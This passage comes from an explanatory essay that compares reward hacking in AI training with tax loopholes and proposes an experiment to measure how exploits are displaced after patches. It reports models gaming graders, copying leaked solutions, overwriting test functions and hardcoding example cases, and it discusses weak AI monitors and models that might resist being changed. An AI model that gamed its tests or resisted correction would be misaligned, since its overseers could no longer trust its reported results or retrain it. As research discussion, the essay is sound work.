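3. Training rewards the plans with the highest scores and gives nothing to a plan that violates a patch.
4. The system turns each successful loophole into a written patch and adds it to the rules.

With the 32 real regulations, the model rediscovered loopholes matching 61 percent of the removed amendments. It found only 43 percent when it saw a growing list of patches but did not learn from its scores. In the environment built on international profit-shifting rules, the trained model found 80 percent.

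The researchers multiplied the points that a plan lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. These heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes. Changes to the training method also had little effect. In three environments where the model had found 70 percent of the removed amendments on average, the best defence reduced this to 57 percent.

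Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments. By the end of training in one about airline tickets, the model had found 65 distinct loopholes and faced 54 patches. Later plans often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed the wording to fit the patch, as the Arbital article predicts.

But the value of these loopholes did not keep growing. Every run reached its best score by the 50th round, and in four of the five runs, no plan passed in the last round. By then the patches may have blocked most of the loopholes worth using, or there may have been so many patches that even an honest plan could not pass. The number of loopholes doesn't show which happened, just as the number of disclosed tax schemes doesn't show how much tax people avoided.

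There are other reasons for caution. The real regulations and their loopholes are public, so the model's earlier training data may have included them. In 20 invented worlds, where memory should help less, the trained model found 52 percent of the planted loopholes, while sampling many plans from the untrained model found 61 percent. Training therefore had an advantage only in some settings. Another language model simulates the whole society in these experiments, and Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

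### What happens after developers block an exploit

Developers constantly patch real training systems. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes many defences as one-time repairs with no monitoring for later exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends that any report of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

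One result suggests that closing loopholes can mostly stop AI systems from exploiting them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that can run code and edit files, making the test environment more secure cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. If they had switched to other exploits that the benchmark could detect, the rate would not have fallen so far. But the models received no further training, in which they might have learned new exploits. The result is like a measurement of tax avoidance taken the day after a new law, before promoters have had time to respond.

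Evidence from training is harder to interpret. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on a method for training AI agents on many tasks together, reports that the model was copying solutions left in files it could open. In one early run, copying accounted for 12 percent of all attempts at a group of coding tasks and 43 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Removing the leaks and protecting the tests ended a large source of false success, but only a count of all exploits before and after these changes could show whether others took its place.

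Patches also have drawbacks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes another model trained this way. Its developers fixed 14 sets of tasks in which the model could recover the answer from somewhere it should not have looked. They also fixed 23 in which the grading hid valid results or the safeguards blocked honest work. American companies made a similar complaint about broad tax rules in 1999. The developers found many of the flaws by watching what the model did, after missing them when they read the code.

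These projects show that developers do close leaks in their reward systems one at a time, whereas Christiano had replied that sensible developers would abandon designs that need endless exclusions. However, a model trained on a patched reward does not necessarily pursue that reward as its goal.

### How AI systems differ from tax planners

An AI system can search for loopholes with far less effort than a tax lawyer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of models that learn from an AI judge, a single training run produces 76,800 answers. But even that many attempts may not be enough to learn a loophole. The researchers built a judge that accepted any answer written without the usual box around it, and a model could learn to exploit this after about 300 accepted answers. A model that had not been primed with such answers produced only five of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned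 to exploit the flaw. A tax promoter reads a new law and designs a scheme to get around it, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the system happens to try, so a loophole that is easy to exploit may go unused. A more capable model may try more things, or reason about the rules as a promoter does.

Training for reward may matter as much as general ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison that found exploits in 0.6 percent of tasks for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for a sibling model with further reinforcement learning. The survey does not conclude from such comparisons that larger models cheat more.

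Penalties also work differently on AI systems. A tax planner may give up a scheme for fear of losing money, her licence or her freedom. For a model in training, a penalty is just a lower score, and it has no effect on a plan that avoids detection. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that sanctions such as confiscating assets or shutting a system down would reliably deter AI agents, because their motives may be unlike those of people or companies. He would prefer agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct and respect its spirit, but considers it an open question whether anyone can build them. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who expects an AI that knew all the world's laws and had the goal of "maximum profit legally" to find some loopholes that no human would understand or even notice.

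Tax authorities can ask a court to look past the form of a scheme, and AI developers can try something similar. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tests a written policy that forbids any method of passing an evaluation without a correct, general solution. The policy lists examples but applies to anything that fits the definition, just as the economic substance doctrine applies to schemes not yet listed. The experiment also gives the model a way to report a faulty test instead of exploiting it.

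Someone still has to apply such a standard, and developers often use another AI model because people cannot read millions of attempts. The approval bias in Shelter Check suggests this may work poorly, as does a result from Liu and colleagues, whose model recognised only 37 percent of its own loopholes when asked to criticise them.

Developers have a political advantage over legislators. Family firms helped persuade Congress to repeal a broad estate tax rule, and wealthy families have kept the GRAT for decades. A model in training has no lobbyists, and its developers can rewrite a scoring rule overnight. But they do face commercial pressure to fix only today's visible problem. The Arbital article predicts that this approach will produce systems that become unsafe as they grow more capable. Models may also gain some influence over their own rules. Kolt notes that Anthropic credits several Claude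 models as contributors to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. He warns that AI agents that help write or enforce the law could make it more lenient towards themselves.

The largest difference is that a developer can change the AI system itself, while a tax authority can make avoidance less profitable but cannot make planners stop wanting to save tax. A developer can retrain a model, return to an earlier version or delete it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that steers unwanted learning into one part of a network, which the developer can then remove.

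The method failed in a sorting task where the model could not easily tell which prompts were exploitable. The model tried the exploit on every prompt and never learned to sort, so removing the unwanted part left no good behaviour. Lowering the reward for exploits that the developers could detect worked slightly better. According to the paper, removing that reward entirely should solve the problem if developers can detect enough of the exploits. So developers who can change the optimizer still have to write a good rule. Their power to change it may also weaken with time, because systems may become capable enough to resist being changed, a concern raised in the Arbital article.

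### An experiment to measure displacement

Researchers could measure displacement much more directly in AI training than in tax, because they can train the same model twice, once with a loophole open and once with it closed. They cannot rerun the American economy without the 1986 tax act.

Two recent studies contain useful parts of such an experiment. *SimHack* (2026) uses one set of programming problems in two versions, each with its own loophole. In one version the model can replace the function that tests its code, and in the other it can pass by handling only the examples in the question. The study labels every answer as an exploit, a correct solution or something else. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeats four of its training runs with a rule that blocks one pattern of answer.

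A displacement experiment would put two or more loopholes in the same environment and close one of them. The invented results below illustrate how to interpret such an experiment.

| Share of answers after training | Both loopholes open | Loophole A closed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 40% | 0% |
| Exploit B | 5% | 25% |
| Correct solution | 45% | 60% |
| Other | 10% | 15% |

Closing loophole A removed exploits from 40 percent of the answers, but exploit B grew by 20 percentage points, so displacement was 50 percent (20 ÷ 40). The patch still helped, because correct solutions rose by 15 percentage points.

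The timing of the patch should vary too. A model that has never used A may respond differently from one that has relied on it for hundreds of steps, just as a new investor differs from a client whose shelter has just closed. Each version needs several runs, since chance affects which exploit a model tries first. People should also read a sample of the high-scoring answers to catch any unplanned third exploit, which would otherwise lead them to underestimate displacement.

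This experiment could test the Arbital argument. If the argument is right, displacement should rise with model capability and length of training, and a patch that covers a whole class of exploits should hold longer than one that covers a single trick. Armstrong's hope would have some support if displacement stays low as models improve, or if models that have been through many patches begin to avoid exploits that no patch covers.
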